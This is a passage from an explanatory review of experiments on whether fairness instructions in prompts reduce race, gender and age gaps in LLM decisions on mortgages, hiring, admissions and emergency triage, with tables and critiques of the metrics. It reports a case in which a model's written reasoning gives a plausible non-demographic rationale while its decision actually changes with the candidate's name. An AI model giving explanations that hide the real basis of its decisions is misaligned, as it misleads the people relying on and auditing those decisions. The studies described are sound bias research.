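### Whose outcomes changed

A gap can close because one group does better or because the other does worse. Bowen and colleagues also ran the 1,000 applications without the race line, so their estimates show which happened. The table compares each group's results with those blinded decisions. A plus sign means more approvals or a higher interest rate.

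| Prompt | Approval, white | Approval, Black | Interest rate, white | Interest rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated, no instruction | +0.8 points | −7.7 points | −5 basis points | +30 basis points |
| Race stated, "use no bias" | +1.0 points | +1.1 points | −16 basis points | −2 basis points |
| Race stated, "comply with" fair-lending law | −3.4 points | −5.8 points | +13 basis points | +38 basis points |

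With "use no bias", Black applicants got almost the same interest rate as when the prompt didn't mention race. A gap remained because white applicants' rates fell to 16 basis points below what they got when race wasn't mentioned. So the instruction roughly removed the penalty for being Black and enlarged a small advantage for being white. Another possibility is that the instruction makes GPT-4 Turbo lower everyone's interest rate, whether or not the prompt mentions race. Bowen and colleagues didn't try it on applications without a race line, which would have settled this.

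The second instruction, in the table's last row, told GPT-4 Turbo to comply with the "Fair Lending Act and ECOA". ECOA is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending. This instruction reduced the gaps less than "use no bias" did. It cut the approval gap by about 70%, to 2.4 percentage points, and the interest-rate gap by about 30%, to 25 basis points.

With this instruction, white applicants' approval rate fell by 4.2 percentage points and their interest rates rose by 18 basis points. Black applicants' approval rate rose slightly, but their interest rates also rose, by about 8 basis points. The interest-rate gap narrowed only because white applicants' rates rose more. A bank that adopted the instruction and monitored the gap would record an improvement while charging Black borrowers more than before.

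Mentioning the law worked well with Claude 2.0 and less well with GPT-4 Turbo, but the two instructions differed in most other ways. Tamkin and colleagues stated explicitly that discrimination both for and against a group was forbidden, while Bowen and colleagues named two laws without explaining what they required. A bare reference to lending law might make a model more cautious in general, which would fit the higher rates and lower approvals for white applicants. This is speculation, since nobody has tested the two wordings on the same model.

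### How far the mortgage result extends

Bowen and colleagues tested their instructions only on applications that stated the applicant's race. Without an instruction, names and cities associated with Black people also led to somewhat worse terms, but it is unknown whether "use no bias" would help there. GPT-4 Turbo also suggested interest rates 17 basis points higher for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds, and the researchers didn't try to remove that gap. They found no significant difference between men and women.

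The default gap was also unstable. When the researchers repeated the original experiment in July 2024, three months after the first run, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points and the interest-rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. They didn't retest the instruction "use no bias", which had moved the approval gap by 8.6 percentage points in April, almost exactly the size of the gap at the time. In July, the instruction would have left a gap of about 5 points if its effect is a fixed amount, but almost none if it makes the model disregard race.

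### Later tests and newer models

*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) comes closest to repeating Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, but its results are less encouraging. Working with the Dutch government agency for employment and social security, Huijzer and Chen adapted the 70 questions for use in English and Dutch and put them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Like Claude 2.0, both models tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans.

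The best instruction required identical answers whatever the person's age, name, gender or race, cast the model as an expert in unbiased decisions, and laid out steps for picking out the relevant facts before deciding. On average, it reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%. Across all the instructions tested, the average reduction was 15% when the prompt stated gender and background, and 9% when names implied them. In English, every instruction reduced GPT-4o's gap, but not every instruction reduced GPT-3.5's.

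Huijzer and Chen's 27% reduction isn't directly comparable with the near-zero scores that Tamkin and colleagues reported, because the two studies measured different things. For each question, Huijzer and Chen subtracted the lowest group's score from the highest. This gap stays above zero even when no consistent bias remains, because the model also reacts to trivial changes in wording. Tamkin and colleagues' score averages such reactions away. Huijzer and Chen also wrote their own instructions and didn't include the "illegal" or "redacted profile" wordings that had worked best on Claude 2.0. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it shows that a sensible-sounding instruction can leave most of a gap in place.

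Some early tests found no race or gender gap for an instruction to reduce. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, gave models résumés to summarise and to match to job categories. In the workshop version, *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models*, they conclude that the models were robust across race and gender but differed in how they handled pregnancy and political affiliation. Neither task involved deciding whether to hire anyone. This may matter, because Huijzer and Chen found almost no bias when their models summarised a case, but found bias when the same models had to decide it. The pregnancy result also matters in practice, because an instruction that lists only race, gender and age doesn't tell the model to ignore pregnancy.

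All of the instructions described so far were tested on models from 2024 or earlier, and the default gaps seem to have changed since. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tests fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 to the frontier models of 2026, on whether to advance a candidate to a phone interview. Only one favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured male names. An employer using a recent model is therefore unlikely to face the kind of gap that Bowen and colleagues closed, at least when names are the only signal of race. Claude 2.0 may be the better guide, since its racial bias ran in the opposite direction, but it dates from 2023.

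## Instructions that move decisions away from the blinded answer

An instruction can close a gap and still make the decisions worse. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to comply with fair-lending law, the approval gap narrowed mostly because the model approved fewer white applicants. Two other studies found much larger side effects. In one, small models started rejecting or accepting almost everyone. In the other, the instructions moved two models' answers further from the ones they gave without seeing race or gender.

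### Rejecting or accepting almost everyone

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small downloadable models, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, on invented applicants to 20 universities and for 40 kinds of job. College applicants had a random grade average, number of clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. Job applicants had random years of experience, degrees and referrals. Only the name signalled race. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No".

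Without an instruction, Gemma admitted 62% of college applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names. LLaMA's largest gap was in hiring, where it accepted 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with white names.

Nguyen and Tan measured such differences by comparing the answers for the same qualifications under an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a white name, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. Their BiasScore is the standard deviation of the four answers, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 if all four answers agree, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split two against two. Gemma's default score of 13.54 in admissions therefore means the name changed the answer for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

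Nguyen and Tan then added one sentence to the end of the prompt, following the wordings Tamkin and colleagues had used on Claude 2.0. The table gives the BiasScore for each wording, with the overall acceptance rate in brackets.

| Added sentence | Gemma, admissions | Gemma, hiring | LLaMA, admissions | LLaMA, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 (55.4%) | 8.55 (64.4%) | 14.20 (52.3%) | 26.79 (69.4%) |
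| Do not discriminate | 19.60 (30.2%) | 20.34 (44.1%) | 0.87 (99.4%) | 1.79 (99.0%) |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 (42.0%) | 20.63 (28.4%) | 0.05 (99.9%) | 1.30 (99.1%) |
| "Very important" that demographics have no influence | 5.49 (3.8%) | 0.00 (0.0%) | 0.00 (100.0%) | 0.60 (99.6%) |
| No support for affirmative action | 0.00 (0.0%) | 0.00 (0.0%) | 16.52 (80.3%) | 0.65 (99.8%) |

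Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score by 45% in admissions and more than doubled it in hiring. Mentioning the law, which had worked well on Claude 2.0, didn't help. The sentence about affirmative action brought Gemma's score to zero, but only because Gemma rejected everyone. LLaMA's scores mostly fell because it accepted nearly everyone.

With the instruction, a larger share of Gemma's acceptances in admissions depended on the applicant's name, even though its score fell from 13.54 to 5.49. At an acceptance rate of 3.8%, the highest possible score is about 6.5, which would require every accepted applicant to have three rejected counterparts who differed only in name. Gemma's score is 84% of that maximum, so at least 84% of its acceptances depended on the name, compared with at most 42% without the instruction.

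The same sentence made one model stricter and the other more lenient, so its meaning alone can't explain the result. The rest of the prompt may matter more. Nguyen and Tan told Gemma to be very selective, and in hiring they told LLaMA not to be too harsh. They adjusted such details for each model to get decisions that differed by race, because many prompts led a model to accept everyone, reject everyone or show no bias. Even without a fairness instruction, LLaMA accepted nearly all college applicants when the profile was in prose instead of a bulleted list, so its reaction to "do not discriminate" may have little to do with discrimination.

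A higher BiasScore also doesn't have to mean more racial bias. Like Huijzer and Chen's gap, it includes reactions unrelated to race, such as to something else about the name "Connor" or "Diego". Comparing more groups widens such a spread too, even when the groups don't differ. Six random draws are spread about 2.25 times as widely as two. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they overlooked this in an earlier draft. They had found that the scores of six groups were spread about 2.4 times as widely as two runs on the same input, and took this for a substantial disparity.

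Gemma is biased by default, since its acceptance rates differed significantly between most pairs of races. But Nguyen and Tan's results for the instructions aren't broken down by race, so Gemma may have become more sensitive to names in general. Giving each profile four names of the same race and calculating the same score would show how much of the increase was due to race.

### How far the answers moved

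Unlike Nguyen and Tan, Christian and Mazor had blinded decisions to compare with. They rebuilt 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios as fixed templates, so that versions of a scenario differ only in race, gender and the grammar that goes with them. Filling each template with every combination of two genders and four races gives 520 prompts, and another 65 mention neither attribute.

For each of the 520 prompts, they took the model's log odds of "yes", subtracted the log odds it gave on the blinded version, and dropped the sign. The average of these differences is the mean distance from the blinded answer:

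| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| What if you didn't know them? | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Redact within the conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded decision. Qwen's default shift of 1.34 takes a 50% chance of "yes" to 79% or 21%, and a shift of 5.46 takes it to 99.6% or 0.4%. The "if you didn't know" instruction, the most direct request for the blinded decision, produced the answers furthest from it.

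The reported standard errors, at most 0.35, may be too small. Their size suggests that they were calculated as if the 520 prompts were independent, but results for the eight versions of a scenario are probably correlated. The smaller increases for GPT-4.1, from 3.85 to 4.64 and 4.85, are therefore less certain than the increase to 9.24.

Someone who looked only at the gaps between groups would have reached a more favourable conclusion. Both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women even grew slightly under two of them. But on the whole, the differences between groups shrank. (In a few scenarios the favoured group switched.)

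### Why the gap can shrink while the distance grows

The gap can be small even when the distance is large, because a shift that all groups share cancels out of the gap but still counts towards the distance. For example, the imaginary loan model gave both groups a 65% chance instead of the blinded 40%, which left no gap between them.

Suppose a model's blinded log odds of approving a loan are −1.0, a 27% chance of "yes". The other numbers in this table are also invented:

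| Prompt | Log odds, Black applicant | Log odds, white applicant | Gap | Mean distance from −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −0.2 (45%) | −0.8 (31%) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Race stated, with an instruction to ignore it | +2.1 (89%) | +1.9 (87%) | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The instruction cuts the gap between the two applicants by two-thirds and makes the distance from the blinded answer six times as large. The lender now treats the applicants almost equally, but it approves most people the blinded model would turn down.

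Christian and Mazor's results fit this pattern. Merely stating race and gender made Qwen more likely to say "yes" than when it was blinded, and it still leaned towards "yes" under each of the first three instructions. GPT-4.1 also became more positive when told to ignore race and gender. One possible reason is that a warning about discrimination makes a refusal look risky, but the experiment doesn't test this.

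The "if you didn't know" instruction raised the chance of "yes" most in scenarios where the blinded answer would have been "no". If the same thing happens among applicants for one loan, the weakest applications gain the most, and the model becomes worse at telling strong applications from weak ones. Comparing the average approval rates of two groups wouldn't reveal this, because it can happen equally in both.

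### Redacting within the conversation

Christian and Mazor also tried giving the model a redacted copy of the scenario. They showed it the full version and asked it to rewrite the text without race or gender. They then supplied a correct rewrite, presented as the model's own reply, so that a bad redaction couldn't affect the result. Finally, they asked the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer from the redacted text only.

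With this instruction, race and gender no longer had a statistically detectable effect on either model's answers, so both models passed the usual test of bias. But the mean distance from the blinded answer was 7.25 for GPT-4.1 and 3.81 for Qwen, much larger than with no instruction. GPT-4.1 became more likely to say "yes" than when blinded, and Qwen became less likely.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models couldn't answer as if they had never had the information. But the models may have largely ignored race and gender, which would explain why the gaps disappeared, while the longer conversation and the unusual request shifted their answers for everybody. In that case, the shift would reflect sensitivity to wording rather than a failure to ignore the attributes. The models' answers came close to the blinded ones only when they could consult a separate copy that had never seen the attributes,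 but that result is consistent with both explanations.

### Whether any added text would have the same effect

Two further tests could separate these explanations. One, which Yang and colleagues recommend, replaces the instruction with an irrelevant sentence. The other adds the instruction to a blinded profile, which has no race or gender to ignore. If "ignore all gender and race information" also moves that answer by 4 points of log odds, the sentence itself shifts answers, whatever the profile contains. Neither Christian and Mazor nor Nguyen and Tan report such a test.

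Morla and colleagues included this kind of control in their benchmark, but for a different instruction. To test whether asking a model to reason step by step changes its decisions about applicants and patients, they added a prompt with procedural text of the same length and no request to reason. If both prompts change the answers equally, reasoning isn't the cause of the change.

Christian and Mazor wrote the opening words of Qwen's answers and varied them with the instruction. Under "ignore", for example, the answer began with a statement that Qwen was ignoring gender and race. Qwen's answers may therefore have moved because of the instruction, the altered opening or both. GPT-4.1 had no such openings, and the request that it reply only "Yes" or "No" stayed the same throughout. Its distance from the blinded answer grew too, so the openings can't be the whole explanation.

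Why an answer moved makes no difference to the applicant, but it affects how the prompt's writer can fix the problem. If the instruction itself shifts everyone's answers, a lender could measure the shift on blinded profiles and adjust its approval threshold, or look for a wording that shifts answers less. If the model can't disregard the demographic details it has read, rewording the instruction probably won't be enough.

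### Larger and newer models

Nguyen and Tan chose Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B partly because they wanted access to the models' internal states. These models have 2 billion and 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Few organisations would choose models this small to judge applicants, and the results don't show how a larger model would respond.

Some evidence suggests that the default gap disappears in larger models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests Gemma-3-12B-IT, a newer and larger relative of Gemma 2B, on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names, and the name changed the decision in only 22 pairs. This left almost nothing for an instruction to correct, but the experiment doesn't show whether an instruction would do harm.

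Larger models don't always handle such prompts well, however. GPT-4.1 is much more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, yet its answers were further from the blinded ones under every instruction. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which doesn't test decisions about applicants, found that no prompting method reduced bias consistently across models. One method led Llama 3 70B, more than 20 times the size of Nguyen and Tan's LLaMA, to rewrite every sentence instead of answering the question.

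The best test on newer models comes from emergency medicine. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took more than 9,000 real patient records from a Boston hospital, added invented first names, and made a second version of nearly every record with the opposite gender and a matching name. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In one condition, the prompt told them to use only clinical indicators and not to let demographics influence their judgment.

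The table shows each measure without this instruction and then with it. The gap is the difference between the shares of female and male patients rated level 1 or 2.

| Model | Gap, percentage points | Pairs given different levels | Same level as the hospital's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.1 → 0.6 | 11.7% → 11.7% | 44.3% → 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.4 → 1.9 | 12.0% → 11.3% | 36.4% → 34.3% |
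| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.7 → 0.0 | 43.8% → 48.9% | 35.2% → 33.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.2 → 1.3 | 12.7% → 34.3% | 35.0% → 30.6% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.4 → 2.8 | 9.9% → 38.1% | 37.4% → 31.1% |

For Gemini-3-Flash, the instruction reduced the gap without reducing accuracy, which is the clearest sign that the damage Nguyen and Tan found isn't inevitable. But one pair in nine still received different levels, and those differences came closer to balancing out than before. Nemotron's gap fell to zero even though almost half its pairs received different levels. The instruction made every measure worse for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano. GPT-4.1-Nano's ratings came within one level of the staff's for 86% of patients without the instruction and 73% with it.

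Young and Matthews interpret the jumps for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano as greater sensitivity to gender, but their own data give reason for caution. In another condition, they removed the name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions of a patient identical. Mistral still gave different levels to 13.5% of these pairs, DeepSeek to 11.9% and Nemotron to 63.5%. For these three models, the levels differed about as often as they did between genders, or more often. The instruction may therefore have made Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano less consistent in general, which would still make them poor triage tools but would not be discrimination.

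Gemini is different because it almost always gave identical versions the same level. But when Young and Matthews replaced only the first name with another of the same gender and race, 18.5% of its levels changed. So even a consistent model's answers can change with the name for reasons unrelated to race or gender, which is also the weakness in Nguyen and Tan's BiasScore.

Agreement with hospital staff differs from closeness to the blinded answer, and the staff may themselves have been biased. "Demographics" also includes age, which is a legitimate consideration in an emergency, so a model that fully obeyed the instruction might agree with the staff less often simply because it ignored age.

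The triage study also includes something close to the missing control. Young and Matthews tested a prompt that asked for step-by-step clinical reasoning without mentioning fairness. It increased the share of pairs given different triage levels to 46.9% for both Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, more than the fairness instruction had. Gemini gave 93% of patients level 1, so its gender gap fell to 0.2 points. Asking for reasoning changes how the model works, so the prompt isn't equivalent to irrelevant text. But the results show that an instruction can disrupt decisions or shrink a gap without mentioning demographics.

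### Whether the decisions themselves change

Log odds can change a lot without changing the answer. If GPT-4.1's log odds of "yes" fall from +12 to +3, the distance is 9, but the chance of a "yes" is still 95% and the applicant still gets the loan. Christian and Mazor don't report how many answers changed from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes", so readers can't calculate from their distances how many people were affected.

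This objection is strongest for small distances. A shift of 1.34 can reverse an answer only if the blinded chance of "yes" was between 21% and 79%. A shift of 9.24 towards the other answer reverses anything between 0.01% and 99.99%. Many of GPT-4.1's answers may still not have reversed, because they were even more extreme or moved further in the direction they already leaned. But "if you didn't know" tended to raise the chance of "yes" where the blinded answer was "no", which suggests that some did reverse.

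Some of GPT-4.1's figures are also approximate, because OpenAI's interface gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely next words or fragments. When "yes" or "no" wasn't among them, Christian and Mazor used the probability of the twentieth, which is at least as high as the missing one. This understates the most extreme log odds, and may make the distances too small or too large, depending on whether it affected the blinded answer, the other answer or both.

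The objection doesn't apply to Nguyen and Tan or to Young and Matthews, who counted decisions. When Gemma's admission rate fell from 55% to 30%, about 25 more applicants in every 100 received a "No". It also doesn't apply where an organisation uses the probabilities themselves. A lender that ranks applicants by their chance of "yes", or sends everyone below 98% to a human reviewer, would treat an applicant at 95% differently from one at 99.9%, although the model answers "yes" to both.

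## Instructions tested in realistic hiring prompts

An employer's prompt usually adds context to an applicant's file and a yes-or-no question, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or how few applicants can get an interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added such details to prompts that already told the model not to discriminate. The models chose Black and white candidates at almost the same rate when the prompt was short, but the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points when it included a long text about the company.

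### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks took 120 real résumés of IT workers from the collection Veldanda and colleagues used, and dropped nine very long ones. They gave each résumé Black and white, male and female names with matching pronouns, told the model it was screening candidates, and asked whether to interview the person.

The realistic prompt was for a mid-level IT role at Meta. It listed three cities on the US West Coast and included a long description of the company's culture, copied from its careers page. Other versions replaced Meta with General Motors or Palantir. Some also stated that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interviews and instructed the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

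Every prompt, short or realistic, contained one of four instructions. The table shows the racial gap that remained with the Meta text for seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models that anyone can download. All the gaps favoured Black candidates.

| Instruction | Average gap | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| A short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal | 7.7 points | 1.3 (GPT-4o), 14.4 (Mistral Small 24B) |
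| Tamkin and colleagues' "really really important" wording, with its ban on discriminating for or against any group | 6.4 points | 1.8 (Gemma-2 27B), 10.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| A request to check for hidden assumptions and for requirements that might exclude protected groups | 7.0 points | 0.4 (Gemma-2 27B), 14.9 (Mistral Small 24B) |
| A long statement on fair hiring, which warns that a model may consistently favour one group | 8.5 points | 2.8 (Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B), 13.0 (Mistral Small 24B) |

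Mistral Small 24B changed most. Averaged over the four instructions, its gap grew from 2 points with the short prompt to almost 12 with the Meta text. With that text, it chose 34% of white candidates and 46% of Black ones. The white selection rate was 75% of the Black rate, which is below the US four-fifths threshold. The three commercial models' gaps grew from about 1 point or less to between 6 and 9.

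Gender gaps were mostly smaller and favoured women. Even with the short prompt, GPT-4o chose women about 4 percentage points more often than men with the same résumé.

Each of the four wordings left the smallest gap for at least one model. The "really really important" wording did best on Claude Sonnet 4, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash it left twice the gap that the request to check for hidden assumptions did. That request did about as well as the others, even though it isn't really an instruction to ignore race, since a model has to think about a group to check whether a requirement excludes that group. An employer who finds that a wording works on one model has little reason to expect the same result from another.

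### What the comparison leaves open

Karvonen and Marks conclude that instructions which work in simple tests fail in realistic ones. Their data support the claim of failure in realistic tests better than the claim of success in simple ones, because they report no results without an instruction. The short prompt may have had no racial gap to remove, since Veldanda and colleagues had found none in earlier models with résumés from the same collection, even without an instruction. In the realistic prompt, the gap without the instruction might have been larger, perhaps 20 points, or it might have been the same, or even smaller if mentioning race made the models pay more attention to it.

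The experiment shows that a large gap can remain despite a sensible instruction, and whether one remains is the main question for an employer. It doesn't show how much the instruction reduced the gap.

It is also unclear which part of the company text mattered, since the prompts included the name, locations and culture description together. Karvonen and Marks suspected the passages about diversity, such as the line that Meta needs "as many different voices as we can get". They deleted the whole section containing those passages and retested the three commercial models. Gaps of similar size remained for both race and gender, so that language wasn't the main cause. They also found gaps in the same direction with Palantir's text, but this does little to rule out diversity language, because that text opens with a call for people with a wide range of backgrounds.

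Karvonen and Marks note that most of the realistic prompts had no detailed job description, which a real prompt would include. All the résumés came from one field, and the comparisons covered only Black and white, male and female candidates.

### Reasoning before the answer

The results above come from prompts that allowed only "Yes" or "No". When Karvonen and Marks asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first, the racial gap with the Meta text fell to about zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They describe this as the bias disappearing, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by 2.7 to 5.4 points under all four instructions. They used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this test, so its 2.4-point gap can't be compared directly with Claude Sonnet 4's results without reasoning.

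The gap came back when they added the "top 10%" rule. It rose to 7.4 points for Gemini, 7.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.6 for GPT-4o, with the models still reasoning before they answered. (The rule made them stricter, but not nearly as strict as it asked. Gemini still accepted 47% of candidates.)

In a larger test, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) gave 18 models anonymised résumés with subtle social and cultural cues. Asking the models for a rationale slightly raised the average disparity between groups, from 0.065 to 0.072 when they compared candidates directly and from 0.063 to 0.072 when they scored and shortlisted them. The effect varied by model.

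The written reasoning didn't reveal the preference either. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which is trained to reason at length, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, and again the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one example, neither explanation would give a reader reason to suspect bias if read alone. The résumé described a career in government and military IT. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model called these skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it rejected him, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

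### Whether a stricter standard exposes a hidden preference

The Meta text made every model more selective. Mistral, for example, accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompt and 40% with the realistic one. This may partly explain the larger gaps, though that is an inference from the published figures, not a claim by Karvonen and Marks.

Suppose a model always adds 0.4 to the log odds of "yes" for Black candidates. If it accepts 95% of white candidates, it accepts 96.6% of Black ones, a gap of 1.6 points. If it accepts 50% of white candidates, it accepts 59.9% of Black ones, a gap of about 10 points. The preference is the same in both cases, but it is harder to detect in a test where the model accepts nearly everyone.

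The acceptance rates can be used to test whether strictness is the whole explanation. The fourth column of the table shows the gap each model would have at the Meta prompt's stricter standard if its gap in log odds stayed the same as with the short prompt. If strictness were the whole explanation, the last two columns would match. Positive gaps favour Black candidates, and all figures are averages over the four instructions.

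| Model | Accepted, short → Meta prompt | Gap, short prompt | Gap expected from strictness alone | Gap found with Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% → 80% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% → 83% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% → 53% | −0.7 | −1.4 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% → 40% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 68% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% → 49% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
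| GPT-4o | 75% → 59% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.6 |

Strictness accounts for most of the gap for Gemma-2 27B, about a third of it for Mistral, and a quarter or less for the other five models. These shares are rough because the small gaps in the short prompt are imprecise. Still, for most models, acceptance rates in the short prompt weren't high enough to hide a strong preference. At GPT-4o's 75% acceptance rate, a preference of 0.4 would have produced a gap of 6 or 7 points, but the actual gap was 1.1.

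With the short prompt and the long statement on fair hiring, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 84% of candidates, with a gap of 0.9 points. With the Meta text and the request to check for hidden assumptions, it accepted 82%, with a gap of 7.5 points. The model was about equally selective in both cases, so something else in the prompt must have changed the gap.

The explanation better fits GPT-4o's results with the company text included. Its racial gap was 6.6 points without reasoning, 3.9 with reasoning, and 4.6 with reasoning and the "top 10%" rule. GPT-4o accepted 59%, 80% and 20% of candidates in the three conditions, and in log odds the gaps are similar, at 0.27, 0.24 and 0.29. Reasoning seems to have made GPT-4o more lenient without changing its preference much. Gemini's gap in log odds, by contrast, fell almost to zero with reasoning and returned when the "top 10%" rule was added.

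When acceptance rates are very low, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. Under the "top 10%" rule and the request to check for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of white candidates and 12.6% of Black candidates. The gap was 6.3 points, but Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview.

The calculation is a simplification, because it treats each group's acceptance rate as if it came from one typical candidate. The effect of a small preference depends on how many résumés are close to the line between "yes" and "no". The Meta text might have moved many résumés close to that line, so that a small preference decided more cases than the acceptance rate suggests. Recording the probability of "yes" for each résumé, as Tamkin and colleagues did, would show whether it did.

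### Later tests with other prompts

In the closest later test, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts with and without an instruction, a comparison that Karvonen and Marks left out. They rewrote 60 real résumés in the standard Japanese format, put 12 male and 12 female names on each, and asked five models to score the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at two fictional Japanese companies. The instruction, also in Japanese, told the model to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

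Without the instruction, women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than men with the same résumé, and with it they scored 0.14 points higher. The instruction reduced the gap by an estimated 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.07 to an increase of 0.02. It may therefore have had no effect, and it is unlikely to have removed much more than 40% of the gap. A gap of 0.16 points is small, but it could still decide between candidates with nearly equal scores.

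Hoffstedde and colleagues found that an explicit instruction failed in a prompt that named a company and a role, and they measured the default gap alongside it. They tried only one wording and acknowledge that another might work better. They had no short prompt for comparison, so their result doesn't show that realistic details weaken an instruction.

Other studies suggest that a company name and a moderately strict standard aren't enough to produce a large racial gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used real job postings from large US companies. Its prompts included the company's name, the job title and the location, but no instruction about bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the fourteen models tested, accepted 40% of candidates and favoured those with Black names by 0.4 points. In Karvonen and Marks's Meta prompt, a preview version of the same model accepted 49% and favoured candidates with Black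 names by 8.4 points.

The prompts differed in several ways that could explain this. The job-posting study used short structured profiles for entry-level jobs instead of full résumés, and its prompts didn't include culture text or mention discrimination. The instruction may therefore have contributed to the gap in the Meta prompt, but this is speculation until someone runs that prompt with and without the instruction.

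Newer models give similar results without an instruction. The five that Vohra and Ravikiran tested had almost no racial gap in hiring. They shortlisted 56% of candidates, so a high acceptance rate wasn't hiding a gap. When the models submitted their decisions through a software function, as they might in an automated hiring system, the gap was 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +4.2. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They included expert-reviewed job descriptions, which most of Karvonen and Marks's prompts lacked, and found that names made little or no difference.

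These studies weaken the case that realistic prompts generally produce gaps of 10 points. They don't refute Karvonen and Marks, since none of them combined a long company text with an instruction. They also tested different models, apart from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Whether stronger models obey the instruction better

There is little evidence that more capable models follow instructions more faithfully, partly because a small gap between groups can mean either that a model followed the instruction or that it had no preference to begin with.

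Default gaps sometimes shrink as models get larger. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters favoured Black names by 3.0 points, while the later Llama 3.3 with 70 billion had a gap of only 0.2 points. But names are a weak signal, and in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) stated race and gender outright. They asked 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between two candidates. The models trained to follow instructions chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, and women 13% more often than men. Such preferences appeared in models ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters.

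Wang and colleagues also compared models before and after the stage of training that adapts them to human norms and preferences. Afterwards, the advantage for Black candidates was about five times as large, and the models were much more responsive to qualifications. The training that makes a model useful for screening can therefore also strengthen the kind of preference an employer wants it to ignore. The main comparisons didn't include an instruction to ignore race or gender, so they don't show how well the trained models would have followed one.

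Karvonen and Marks gave all their models the same instructions, and the more capable models did not consistently have smaller gaps. Gemma-3 27B had a smaller gap than Gemma-3 12B, both with the Meta text and with the General Motors text and the "top 10%" rule. This remains true in log odds, so the larger model's higher acceptance rate doesn't fully explain the difference. But Claude Sonnet 4, which is far more capable than either, had about the same gap in log odds with the Meta text as Gemma-3 12B (0.41 and 0.42). Gemma-2 27B, an older model, had the smallest gap.

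Measuring how well a model follows the instruction requires comparing its decisions with and without it. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment, the instruction reduced the standardised gap by about a quarter for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by almost half for DeepSeek-V3, but the gap rose for Llama 3.3 70B. The intervals around these figures overlap, so the differences between models may be due to chance. In the emergency-room study, Gemini-3-Flash did better with the instruction than the much weaker GPT-4.1-Nano, which fits the idea that stronger models follow it better. Christian and Mazor's comparison of GPT-4.1 with a small Qwen model doesn't fit that idea.

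Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, is the newest model in these tests of instructions. It still gave women significantly higher scores than men when told to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

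## Names, places and colleges that reveal a protected attribute

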